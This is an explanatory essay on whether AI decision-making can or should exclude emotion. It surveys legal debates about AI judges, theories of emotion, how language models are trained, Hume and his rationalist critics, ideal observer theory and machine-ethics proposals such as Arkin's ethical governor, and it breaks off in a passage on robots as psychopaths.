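# Emotion and Logic in AI Decision-Making

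## What it means to replace emotion with logic

People often say that artificial intelligence (AI) decides by logic and human beings decide by emotion. The usual example of a logical decision-maker is Spock, the *Star Trek* science officer whose people train themselves not to show feeling. *AI and Spock's ultimate sacrifice* (2026), a Cyprus Mail column about AI, interprets the scene in which Spock chooses to die as emotion governing reason. But in the film, as Spock dies of radiation after saving the ship, he tells his old captain that the choice was logical, because the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few. The same act can be described as emotional or logical, so emotion and logic may not be rival procedures that one could simply swap.

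Some of the clearest recent arguments for and against replacing emotion with logic come from lawyers. The most cheerful argument in favor is Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), the edited text of a debate speech by the media lawyer Zoe McCallum and the AI model Claude. McCallum points out that an AI judge does not get hungry and never has a "difficult morning". She cites a famous study in which human judges granted parole far more often straight after lunch, and notes that other researchers contest it. Because the speech was written for a debate, it does not necessarily reflect either author's opinion.

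*The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports a lecture by Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia. Quinlan accepts that AI may one day produce outcomes that are fairer and more predictable than those of human judges, and equally learned. He fears that law would then become unrecognisable, separated from "qualia", the felt quality of conscious experience, and from the shared understanding between people that, in his view, created the law and sustains it.

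Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, once said that people would never accept machines making emotional or empathetic decisions about their lives. In a May 2025 speech (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), he called that statement perhaps too unequivocal and accepted that some people might prefer a machine to "take the emotion out of" a decision about child custody or the end of a life. He was more guarded in his October speech, *What a Difference a Year Makes* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), where he said that court decisions are a last resort and that machines will arguably never quite mimic a human's emotion, idiosyncrasy, empathy and insight.

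The popular picture runs three claims together:

- AI systems decide without emotion.
- AI systems ought to decide without emotion.
- A machine needs some model of emotion, or some counterpart to it, before its decisions deserve trust.

The claim about how AI systems work could be true and the recommendation false, which is roughly Quinlan's position. The recommendation that machines should decide without emotion could also be right even if today's machines fall short of it. Whether the recommendation conflicts with the claim about trust depends on what "some model" means. A machine could accurately model what the people in front of it feel without having anything like an emotion of its own. The two can both be true if trust needs only that, but not if it needs something inside the machine that works as fear or sympathy does in a person.

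### What an emotion consists of

Philosophers and psychologists don't agree on a definition of emotion, but they agree fairly well on what a typical emotion includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. The hiker sees the bear as dangerous, which psychologists call the appraisal. The hiker's heart rate and blood pressure rise. The experience is unpleasant and brings an urge to run. The hiker's facial expression changes, and their attention fixes on the bear.

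Theorists disagree about which of these parts makes the state an emotion. William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist, held that fear is just the feeling of one's own bodily changes. Critics reply that fear of a bear is about the bear, while the feeling of a pounding heart is only about the heart. Others identify emotions with evaluative judgements, but they have trouble explaining how someone can fear a spider while judging it harmless. A third school identifies emotions with an urgent readiness to act that interrupts whatever else is going on. This account fits fear well but has difficulty with regret, since nobody can change the past.

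Whether a machine can have emotions depends on how emotion is defined. If an emotion requires feeling a bodily change, a program with no body and no experience has none, whatever it does. If appraisal and readiness to act are enough, a program that rates events against its goals and reorders its actions accordingly has at least part of an emotion. The claim that AI has no emotions may therefore be a finding about AI, or it may only follow from the definition used.

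Appraisal also gives emotions a standard of correctness. Fear, for example, is fitting when its object is dangerous. People can justify anger by citing an insulting tone of voice, but they cannot justify a sensation such as the taste of chocolate. This is hard to reconcile with the old habit of opposing emotion to reason. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Plato and Aristotle both treated emotion as an important source of irrationality, though Aristotle also thought that a virtuous person must feel the fitting emotion. The Stoic Seneca wanted to eliminate anger entirely. David Hume was the notable dissenter in the eighteenth century, arguing that reason cannot move anyone by itself and can only find the means of satisfying the passions. The dispute continues in moral philosophy between sentimentalists, who base moral judgement on emotional responses, and rationalists,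 who think reason alone can establish what is right.

Affect is the general word for emotions, moods and feelings of good or bad. Psychologists often place an affective state on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and arousal, which is how intense it is. Panic is unpleasant and high in arousal, gloom is unpleasant and low in arousal, and contentment is pleasant and low in arousal. The scales are useful for measurement but leave out a lot. Fear and anger are close together on both scales, yet in experiments fearful people judged future events pessimistically and angry people judged them optimistically. A study that recorded only "negative emotion" would average these opposite effects together and hide the difference.

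The subject of an emotion matters as much as its kind. Integral emotion is about the decision being made, while incidental emotion comes from something unrelated. A judge who pities a frightened child while deciding where the child will live has an integral emotion. If the same judge is irritable because the train was late, the irritation is incidental, and letting it affect the case is hard to defend. Integral emotion is more difficult to judge because it can draw attention to something that matters, such as the child's fear of one parent, but it can also mislead. For example, a person afraid of flying may drive instead, which is more dangerous.

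McCallum's jokes about lunch and difficult mornings concern incidental influences (hunger is strictly a bodily state, but it would act in the same way). The jokes don't address integral emotion, which is closer to what Quinlan fears losing, so McCallum and Quinlan could both be right.

Psychologists also distinguish the emotions a person feels now from those they expect to feel later. A student choosing a university course may consider how much they would regret a bad choice. A machine could predict the student's regret without feeling any itself.

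### Four meanings of emotion in a machine

People use "emotional AI" to describe very different systems. A system may recognise emotion in others, for instance by labelling a caller's voice as angry. It may express emotion through words, a tone of voice or a face on a screen. It may have functional emotions, meaning internal states that influence its behaviour as emotions would, whether or not it experiences them. Or it may feel emotion, meaning that it experiences the emotion consciously. Affective computing, the engineering field that builds systems to recognise, express or use emotion, has worked mostly on recognition and expression. In their survey of the field, *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue for also building emotion states into a system's internal representations and decisions. They add that this does not directly imply that the AI feels anything in a human-like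 way.

Ordinary software can recognise emotion, express it and have a crude functional version of it. A hypothetical robot that carries medicine around a hospital could do all three. Its camera software labels a patient's face as distressed, and the robot lowers its voice and plays a sympathetic sentence that a programmer wrote. A number in its memory, which the programmer named "caution", rises as the battery runs down, and above a certain value it makes the robot slow down and drop its less urgent errands. An engineer could remove any two of these functions and leave the third running, and nothing in the design requires the robot to feel anything. Li and colleagues describe similar behaviour in experiments with iCub, a child-sized research robot, in which robots with battery sensors moved more cautiously as power ran low, although no programmer had labelled the behaviour as anxiety.

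The example shows that a soothing voice, or a state that works like worry, is not enough to establish that a machine feels, though it does not prove that machines cannot feel. Even specialists switch between the different meanings of emotion. Li and colleagues discuss DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by trial and error. They write that the model's unexpected "eureka moments" during training evoke the thought that it "may appear to feel" satisfaction or excitement. But a delighted phrase in a model's output is emotional expression. To show a functional emotion, a researcher would have to find a state inside the model that changes what it does next, and showing felt emotion would require still more evidence.

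The claim that AI decides without emotion can mean several things, depending on the sense of "emotion". It is false of a system that bases its decisions on the emotions it recognises in people. Experiments can test whether a particular system's decisions involve functional emotion, but there is no accepted test for felt emotion.

The distinction also applies to McCallum's speech. Among the advantages of AI judges, it lists AI's improving ability to recognise faces and evaluate human emotions, which would help in assessing whether a witness is credible. The ideal judge in this account would be free of incidental emotion but would still depend on information about other people's emotions.

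### Which machines work by logic

Some AI systems literally decide by logic. A rule-based program derives conclusions from premises that people have written. Suppose a lender writes two rules: anyone who has missed two payments is in arrears, and nobody in arrears gets a loan. A clerk enters the fact that Dana has missed two payments. The program applies the first rule and adds a new fact, that Dana is in arrears. It then applies the second rule and rejects the loan. It stops when the rules yield nothing new. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and anyone can check the reasoning step by step. Dana's distress affects the result only if someone has written a rule about distress.

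Even here, neither rule came from logic. Somebody decided that two missed payments should count rather than four, perhaps out of prudence or out of fear of another bad year. Hume's point about reason and the passions applies well to this program, which works out what follows from people's earlier decisions about what matters.

A language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, has no such list of premises. Developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing, with the single task of assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of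 them, to lower the average penalty.

Human writing is full of emotion, from love letters to pleas for mercy. What comes next in an angry letter depends on the anger, so a model will predict better if it learns how angry people write and what they tend to do. This argument concerns what training rewards and does not by itself show what any model contains. Researchers have since found emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as "desperate".

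Developers then train the model to act as an assistant. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Li and colleagues object that a model trained this way never learns whether a comforting answer comforted anyone, only which phrases people rate highly. They also think that aiming at average preferences suppresses emotional variety and produces a uniform "helpful assistant" manner. If they are right, the even tone that makes an assistant resemble Spock comes from human approval, and is weak evidence about how the model reaches a decision.

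Language models can write valid proofs, and a rule-based checker can verify them line by line. A proof that passes is logical in the strict sense, even though the model produced each line by learned prediction. No such checker exists for custody disputes. A model's written reasons there may look like a deduction, but no rule guarantees that each step follows from the last or that the reasons describe what caused the model's answer.

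McCallum writes that early language models were biased because they learned from human data, and she expects careful data selection and further training to seriously reduce the problem. Emotional patterns can enter the same way, and developers may be able to reduce those too. But the fact that a machine doesn't get hungry doesn't show that it lacks these patterns.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

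Philosophers can use argument to work out whether moral judgement needs emotion on a given view of morality, and whether an unfeeling judge is a coherent ideal, but not what goes on inside a particular program.

To learn whether people need emotion to judge well, researchers have studied patients with brain damage and offenders whose emotional responses are weak. Brain damage seldom affects only emotion, however. Both groups are also humans missing part of a human system, and a machine that never had that system might reach good decisions in another way. Experiments on ordinary people avoid the first problem. Researchers can randomly assign participants to a mood or task and so show that emotion changed their judgements, though the emotions are usually mild and the dilemmas imaginary.

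Engineers have built robots and programs with emotion-like mechanisms. If one of them performs better at a task with its mechanism than without it, the mechanism is useful for that task. This doesn't show that the mechanism is necessary, since another design might do as well.

Researchers can alter the emotional wording of a prompt and count how often a language model's choice changes. A change is evidence against the view that emotion does not affect the model's reasoning, but it does not show whether the cause is an internal state that works like pity or a learned association between sad stories and lenient answers. Researchers can learn more by steering the model, which means adding or subtracting an emotion vector while it runs and observing how its behavior changes. Steering can show that an internal state has effects like those of an emotion, but not that the model feels the emotion.

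Comparisons of human judges and language models on the same cases measure how much their decisions differ, and sometimes whose decisions sympathy affects. Judging which decides better requires a separate standard for the right decision. Studies of public trust measure whether people will accept a machine's verdict, but people may accept a bad verdict or reject a good one.

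## Philosophical arguments on whether moral judgement needs emotion

Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher of the early eighteenth century, thought people discover moral truths by reason, just as they do the truths of arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he considered denying that killing an innocent person is wrong as irrational as denying that three times three is nine. If Clarke was right, a being with no emotions could work out what it ought to do. David Hume disagreed, and much of the later argument about emotion and morality starts from his reasons.

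### Hume's argument from motivation

Hume, in *Of Morals*, the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, argued in three steps:

1. Moral judgements move people to act.
2. Reason alone cannot move anyone to act.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

Hume based the first premise on ordinary experience. The thought that an act would be unjust often stops people from doing it, and if such thoughts had no effect, teaching morality would be pointless.

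Hume had already defended the second premise in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier chapter of the *Treatise*. He argued that people use reason to compare ideas, as in mathematics, and to trace causes and effects. A merchant who adds up what he owes learns a number, but he pays only because he wants to settle the debt. Knowing that one thing causes another likewise does not motivate someone who cares about neither. Hume thought reason cannot hold back a passion either, because only an opposite impulse could do that. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

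By "passion" Hume meant desires as well as emotions. Some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, can be so calm that people mistake them for reason, so someone who seems to decide coldly may be acting on a calm passion. Hume's argument, if it works, therefore shows only that a moral judge must want or care about something, which need not involve any very noticeable feeling. Many of Hume's successors use their terms just as broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* counts desires, plans and dispositions as "sentiments", alongside emotions and feelings.

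Hume also attacked Clarke's comparison of morality with arithmetic. If wrongness were a relation that reason could detect, like one number being twice another, it would be present wherever that relation held. Hume gave the example of a sapling that grows from an oak's acorn until it overtops and kills the parent tree. He saw the same relations here as when a child murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. To the objection that the sapling chose nothing, Hume replied that a choice is only a different cause of the same relations. His reply is not very convincing, since Clarke was talking about relations between rational beings, which do not hold between trees.

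Hume's other example, wilful murder, is harder to answer. He argued that anyone who looks in the murder for the fact we call vice will find motives, intentions and actions, but not the vice itself until they notice their own disapproval. He compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which scientists of his day located in the perceiver.

### Replies from rationalists

Hume's argument works only if his first premise means that moral judgements motivate people by themselves, without a separate desire to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* calls this premise controversial and notes that Hume offered no support for it. But a severely depressed woman may believe that she ought to visit her sick father and feel no inclination to go. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that moral judgement and motivation are separate, and certain brain-damaged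 patients may be real examples of people who judge without being motivated.

The contemporary philosopher Michael Smith defends a weaker link. *Belief, reason, and motivation* (Copp, 1997) summarises it as the claim that a person who believes that morality requires an act either has some motivation to do it or is "practically irrational". On this view, the depressed woman is not a counterexample, because she does make the moral judgement and is irrational in not being motivated by it. The weaker link does little to support Hume, because moral judgements could still be beliefs that people reach by reasoning, provided that rational people act on them. Copp thinks that Michael Smith fails to establish even this weaker link.

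Immanuel Kant rejected the second premise. In a passage quoted on the blog *Reading Nagel Part I* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Nagel explains the difference between Hume and Kant through what Kant called hypothetical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative tells people what they have a motive to do because of a desire they already have, so it applies only to people with that desire. Nagel writes that Hume thought no other kind of imperative was possible. Kant thought that moral duties apply to people whatever they want. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagined a man whose grief has extinguished all his sympathy for others, but who still helps someone because it is his duty. For Kant, this act has a moral worth that helping out of warm feeling lacks.

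Kant allowed that such a man has one relevant feeling, respect for the moral law, but he held that reason produces it. A follower of Hume can answer that this respect is just another calm passion, perhaps one the man's parents taught him. The man would behave the same way on either account, so the example cannot show which is right.

Christine Korsgaard, a leading modern Kantian, changed what the two sides were arguing about. *Skepticism about practical reason* (Korsgaard, 1986) separates doubt about whether reason can motivate anyone from doubt about whether reason can by itself show us what to do, and argues that the first always depends on the second. Suppose somebody proved by reason alone that people ought to keep their promises, and a man followed the proof but had no inclination to keep his. Hume would take his indifference as evidence that reason does not motivate. Korsgaard would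 say that the man is failing to be rational, as people do when rage or exhaustion stops them from taking the obvious means to their own ends. Her point is good, but it does not supply a proof that reason alone requires us to keep promises. In later work, she writes that many commentators have tried to make sense of Kant's attempts to find a foundation for the moral law, and argues that the best account combines elements of two of his arguments.

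The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hume's inference from his premises to his conclusion also seems to depend on a doubtful principle: if A alone cannot produce a result, and B does produce it, then A alone cannot produce B. For example, a key-cutting machine cannot open doors, but it can make keys that do. Similarly, reason might produce moral judgements that then motivate people. Hume could reply that the machine does open doors indirectly, and that reason cannot motivate even indirectly. But then he would be assuming in his second premise that reason cannot produce a motivating moral judgement, which is what he set out to prove.

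Hume's argument is therefore not a proof, but it remains a serious challenge to rationalists, who have to show what reason could require of people regardless of what they care about.

### The eviction of a tenant whose child was dying

Suppose a housing officer must decide whether to evict Ruth, a tenant who missed the final deadline for paying her arrears. Her child was dying in hospital that week. The officer might reason like this:

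- The office ought to evict every tenant who misses the final deadline.
- Ruth missed the final deadline.
- So the office ought to evict Ruth.

This argument is valid: true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. A logician could confirm that without knowing what a tenant is, because every argument of the same form is valid. But a colleague could reply with another valid argument:

- The office ought never to evict a tenant for missing a deadline because her child was dying.
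- Ruth missed the deadline because her child was dying.
- So the office ought not to evict Ruth for missing it.

The officer and the colleague agree on all the facts about Ruth. They can use logic to show that their two rules conflict in her case, so at least one rule needs an exception, but they cannot use it to decide which rule should have the exception.

More facts would not settle whether the office ought to evict, either. The lease may permit eviction, and forty families may be waiting for a flat, but neither fact is a judgement about what the office ought to do. Hume complained that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Many twentieth-century philosophers took him to mean that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises, a thesis that R. M. Hare called "Hume's Law". Other interpreters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,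 think Hume meant only that people first discover virtue and vice through feeling. They can then infer some moral conclusions from facts, including facts about how character traits affect observers' feelings. On that reading, the officer could draw a moral conclusion from how people respond to such evictions, but the inference would still depend on feelings.

In practice, most officials would accept some version of both rules and weigh them. Let *r* be the weight of enforcing the deadline and *m* the weight of mercy, and suppose the office evicts only when *r* is greater than *m*. If *r* is 3, Ruth stays when *m* is 5 and is evicted when *m* is 2. A calculator can compare the two weights without error, but only after someone has chosen them.

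Hume would trace the weights to passions, such as compassion for Ruth, concern for the waiting families, or a liking for order. A Kantian would ask the officer to state the principle behind her decision and consider whether she could will that everyone act on it. Her principle might be "enforce deadlines whatever has happened to the person who missed them". But illness or a death could make the officer miss a deadline too, and she will sometimes need others to make allowances for her, so she cannot consistently will that nobody ever make them. Kant gave a similar argument against a man who wants to live in a world where nobody helps anyone.

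This reason for mercy does not mention compassion. A follower of Hume will ask why the officer cares what would happen to her, and will suspect that the answer is a desire. The Kantian can reply that any rational being with limited powers needs help to pursue any aims at all. But even if the Kantian is right, the argument yields only a duty to make some allowances. It does not determine the value of *m*, or whether Ruth should get another week or another year.

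In his version of rationalism, Michael Smith asks what the officer would want herself to do if she were fully rational. He thinks being rational partly means having desires that fit together. If she excused a tenant in a coma last month, she needs a relevant difference between the cases to refuse Ruth, and she may find none. People do change their minds this way, without needing a new emotion. But an officer who would have evicted both tenants is also consistent. To show that she is wrong, Michael Smith has to add that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same thing in her position. Hume denied this kind of claim, writing that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Copp rejects an earlier claim in the theory, that what people have reason to do is what they would desire if they were fully rational.

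The consistent but merciless officer is the hardest case for rationalists, because nobody has shown what mistake in reasoning she makes. But sentimentalists have a difficulty too. If mercy gets its weight from feeling, it matters whose feeling it is, since the officer would feel far more for Ruth if Ruth were her sister.

### Whether the best judge feels anything

Hume's solution was that people correct their feelings by taking up a common point of view. They set aside their own interests and sympathise with everyone who deals with the person they are judging. Adam Smith developed a fuller account in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759).

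Adam Smith used "sympathy" for what people now call empathy. In his account, an onlooker imagines being in another person's situation and comes to feel something similar, though weaker. The onlooker approves of the other person's feeling if the two feelings match. If Ruth's neighbour imagines her week at the hospital and shares her despair, the neighbour approves of it. If Ruth were furious with a nurse for a trivial remark, the neighbour might be unable to share her fury, and would then disapprove of it.

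Real onlookers can be ignorant or have something to gain. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* explains how Adam Smith dealt with this. In Smith's account, people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. When they realise that the actual bystanders are biased, they imagine one who is well informed and has no stake in the matter. Smith called this imagined bystander the impartial spectator and identified it with conscience. The housing officer would ask how a stranger who knew the whole story would feel about Ruth, the waiting families and the decision.

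The impartial spectator may still share the prejudices of the society that formed it. A slaveholder could imagine a bystander who is fair between slaveholders but ignores the slaves. Ben-Moshe answers that the process has a second stage, in which the spectator represents any person, so that "everyone concerned" includes the slaves. Adam Smith's text leaves it unclear whether there is one spectator or one for each society.

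In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them, including what each person is going through. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and otherwise like a normal human being. In a passage quoted in Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018), Firth considers adding love and compassion to these traits and decides against it. He accepts that a compassionate man may be a better person, but not that he is necessarily a better judge. Firth suggests that compassion is valuable in a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to go with it, and a theory can give the observer those directly.

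Adam Smith's judge reaches a verdict by sharing people's feelings, while Firth's judge imagines those feelings vividly but stays dispassionate. For Firth, the officer should know exactly what Ruth's week was like, but grieving with her would add nothing to the verdict.

Firth's observer still has to react to what it knows, but an all-knowing being that cared about nothing would have no evident reason to favour Ruth's staying over her eviction. If the observer's approval is a mild feeling, as Hume thought, it has at least one sentiment. If approval is something else, Firth needs to explain what it is. Campbell would address this problem by making the observer benevolent, with an impartial concern for the welfare of all conscious creatures.

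Ben-Moshe instead objects that people cannot tell how Firth's observer would react, or why they should care, since, as Firth admitted, any plausible description of it would be a partial description of God. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, also wants a judge with passions, partly because passion provides motivation to act. The objection about motivation seems weaker, since a court can reach the right verdict and leave others to carry it out. Nikodem Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, suggests that software might play part of the spectator's role, but adds that true sympathy requires an understanding of emotions.

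### Emotions as evidence

In Firth's argument, a judge who has the facts does not need emotions. But emotions may help people find some of those facts, or see that they matter.

An emotion can be fitting, as fear is when its object really is dangerous. A fitting emotion need not be useful or kind. Laughing at a funny joke during a funeral is fitting because the joke is funny, even though it is cruel to laugh. The officer's pity for Ruth is fitting if she has suffered a real misfortune, whether or not pity leads to good housing policy.

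Hume could not easily accept that emotions can be correct. In defending his second premise, he wrote that anger, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, does not represent anything and so cannot conflict with truth. He allowed only that a passion can rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit that turns out to taste foul. If anger does represent its object as an insult, the anger itself can be mistaken, and Hume loses one of his main reasons for separating reason from passion. The idea that emotions can be correct therefore helps emotion's defenders but damages Hume's argument, which is the most famous one on their side.

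If someone's integral emotions tend to be fitting, they can be evidence about the things they respond to. Suppose an appeal panel overturns one in ten of the officer's evictions, and she felt uneasy before 80 per cent of the decisions it overturned and 20 per cent of those it upheld. Out of 100 decisions, she would have felt uneasy about 8 of the 10 overturned and 18 of the 90 upheld. When she feels uneasy about a new case, the chance that the panel will overturn her decision is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31 per cent, instead of 10 per cent, which is a good reason to look at the file again. Incidental unease, such as that caused by a late train, would be equally common before both kinds of decision, so the chance would stay at 10 per cent.

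The calculation assumes that the panel is right, but its members presumably have feelings too. Nothing measures injustice the way a thermometer measures temperature, so we can't test everyone's emotions at once. Philosophers also disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify a belief based on emotion. Eilidh Harrison (2021), in *Affective justification*, argues that it isn't, using objections modelled on clairvoyance, in which a person whose hunches happen to be accurate, but who has no idea why, isn't justified in believing them. On Harrison's view, emotions justify beliefs when they come from learned competence, as an experienced nurse's worry might.

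Mark Johnston goes further in *The Authority of Affect*. He argues that someone who has never been moved by beauty, charm or horror is ignorant of those values, much as someone who has never tasted salt is missing something about salt. But he says people need not be moved every time they encounter such a value. A judge who has felt grief might assess Ruth's case calmly. Rationalists can reply that what matters is how badly an eviction would harm Ruth, which a judge could learn from her testimony. It is hard to settle by argument whether testimony is enough for someone who has never felt anything of the kind.

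### Bloom's case against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels, does more harm than good. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up whoever it points at and leaves everyone else in the dark.

One of his examples is an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, who told people about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness on a waiting list for treatment. Most people who were simply asked what to do left her in her place, because other children needed the treatment more. People who were first asked to imagine her feelings tended to move her up the list. Empathy for Sheri made them less fair to the other children. Ruth's case is similar, since the officer can see Ruth but not the forty waiting families.

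Bloom's other main complaint is that empathy is insensitive to numbers. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked some people how much they would give towards a drug to save one child, and asked others about a drug to save eight. The amounts were about the same. When the researchers gave the single child a name and a photograph, people gave more for that child than for the eight.

Bloom's alternative, "rational compassion", is to care about people's welfare without sharing their feelings, and to reason about how to improve it. Critics usually reply that this concern is itself an emotion. It is certainly a passion in Hume's sense, and Bloom does not deny that moral reasoning needs some such motive. His evidence counts against relying on empathy to decide whom to help, but it does not support the idea that a moral judge should care about nothing.

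Adam Smith had noticed the same weakness in sympathy. He imagined a European who would lie awake over losing his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after an earthquake had killed everyone in China. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting them die to save the finger. Smith argued that "reason, principle, conscience", which he identified with the impartial spectator, corrects a sympathy too weak to stop him by itself. Bloom would do without empathy here, while Smith would keep it and correct it. Which policy is better depends partly on how well people can correct their feelings. It also depends on whether compassion is more impartial than empathy, given that most people care far more about their own children than about strangers.

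### What observation could settle

Several of these disputes depend on matters of fact, such as whether people with very little emotion still judge right from wrong, and whether their judgements affect what they do. If such a person gave all the right answers but was unmoved by them, that would seem to refute Hume's first premise. His defenders could reply that the person was only repeating what other people call wrong, without making a moral judgement. For the observation to count as evidence, researchers would have to say beforehand how to distinguish judgement from repetition, for example by testing whether the person can judge new kinds of case and give reasons that other people had not supplied.

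Experiments showing that changing people's feelings changes their judgements would not prove that moral judgement needs emotion, because alcohol also changes people's judgements. Knowing when the change is an improvement would be more informative. Researchers could test whether sadness or anger makes people notice more of the relevant facts in a case or mostly makes them favour the person in front of them. They could then test whether someone or something without those feelings can pick out the same facts in another way.

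## Philosophical arguments on whether machines should decide without emotion

Machine ethics is the study of how machines might make moral decisions and whether people should let them. Some of its founders see a machine's lack of emotion as an advantage. In an article for Scientific American, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson argued that people often behave unethically because they get carried away by emotion, and that they favour themselves and those close to them. The Andersons thought it very possible that a machine without emotions could be impartial, perceive people's emotions and include them in its calculations.

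The simplest calculation they describe follows a form of utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one that brings the most pleasure, minus displeasure, to everyone it affects. For each person, the program multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from −2 to 2, by how many days it will last and how probable it is, then adds up the results. Suppose a care robot is deciding whether to remind a patient to take a painkiller. The reminder will certainly annoy her a little for a tenth of a day (−1 × 0.1 × 1 = −0.1), and it gives her an even chance of a comfortable day (1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5). The total is 0.4. If the robot says nothing, she has a one in ten chance of remembering by herself, for a total of 0.1. The robot therefore reminds her, having taken her annoyance into account without being able to feel annoyed itself.

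A utilitarian calculation can sacrifice one person for the benefit of the majority, so the Andersons prefer machines that weigh several duties. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) describes the Andersons' program MedEthEx, for cases where patients refuse treatment. The Andersons gave it cases with agreed answers, and it worked out a principle that fitted them. A health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or mean losing a large benefit. A refusal that comes from irrational fear is not fully autonomous, so the right answer can depend on the patient's emotions.

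But the agreed answers came from people. If sentimentalists are right, those people relied partly on their feelings, so the program applies judgements based partly on emotion even though it has none. The Andersons could accept this, since their machine would still treat rude and charming patients alike, which human carers find hard.

### Soldiers without fear or anger

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar argument about war. According to Sharkey, he did not expect robots to be perfectly ethical on the battlefield, but was convinced they could do better than human soldiers. He pointed out that a robot does not need to protect itself and that its designers could leave out emotions that might affect its judgement. It might also have better sensors, combine information faster, avoid seeing only what it expects to see, and report abuses by the soldiers around it.

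Better sensors would help a military robot whether or not it had emotions, so the argument against giving it emotions is mostly about fear and anger. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because the driver could be a bomber, while a robot can wait for proof because nobody minds losing it. A soldier whose friend has just died may take revenge on a village, but a robot without emotions would have no such motive.

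Arkin and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for military robots, a program that checks every action the robot's other software proposes. It blocks actions that break the laws of war or that the rules of engagement do not call for. It also checks the expected harm to bystanders against a table of how much is acceptable given the target's military importance. The philosopher Andreas Matthias objected that many of the rules are too unclear for a program to apply. In Kosovo, for example, soldiers could open fire on someone who was "about to commit" an act that endangered life, if there was no other way to prevent it. To apply that rule, a soldier has to work out what a stranger intends. Matthias also noted that a soldier can refuse an immoral order, while the governor cannot question its instructions.

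Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, argues that people hold back from unjustified killing because they feel the weight of harming someone. She thinks robots could not truly understand the value of the lives they took. Arkin and Docherty are mostly talking about different emotions. A robot with no emotions would lack the fear and rage behind some killings, and also the compassion that prevents others. Which effect matters more is a factual question that depends on how often each happens and on whether rules could prevent the killings that compassion now prevents. Arkin did not want to leave out everything that works like an emotion, and he later helped design a robot mechanism modelled on guilt.

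### A dispassionate adviser

In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral adviser" that would leave the decision with a person. The software would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's ideal observer, but it would start from its user's moral principles.

The housing officer deciding whether to evict Ruth could tell an AI adviser that she values mercy, fair treatment and the welfare of the waiting families. The adviser might remind her that she excused a tenant in a coma last month, or estimate how long the next family would have to wait. She would still make the decision and answer for it, so most objections to machines that decide do not apply. But her values may come from her passions, so the adviser would not take emotion out of the decision. If she cared only about deadlines, it would help her enforce them more consistently,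 without mercy.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, also see a use for machine advisers when there is time to deliberate. They warn that people who hand over too much moral work to machines may lose their own moral skills. They see this as a reason to limit how people use these machines, but not to stop building them.

### Three conclusions about machines that feel nothing

Critics of unfeeling machines reach at least three different conclusions, and often move from one to another without saying so:

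- A machine without felt emotion cannot be a moral agent, meaning that it cannot act for moral reasons.
- It cannot be morally responsible, so nobody can fairly blame or punish it.
- It cannot decide well.

Showing that unfeeling machines are not moral agents, or are not responsible for what they do, does not show that they decide badly. A program that ranks emergency patients might save more lives than any nurse, though it would make no sense to blame it for a mistake. A cruel surgeon decides badly even though he is a moral agent and is responsible for what he does.

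The term "moral agent" is also ambiguous. In *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn uses "artificial moral agent" for a system that can recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation and take them into account in its decisions. She distinguishes such functional agents from full moral agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. The Andersons want to build functional agents, but some of their critics think a system must be either a tool or a full moral agent.

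### Robots as psychopaths

In 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that if morality depends on emotions, a robot that only follows rules would be like a psychopath. It might know that hurting people is forbidden, but it would not care about them. He thought such robots would be dangerous.

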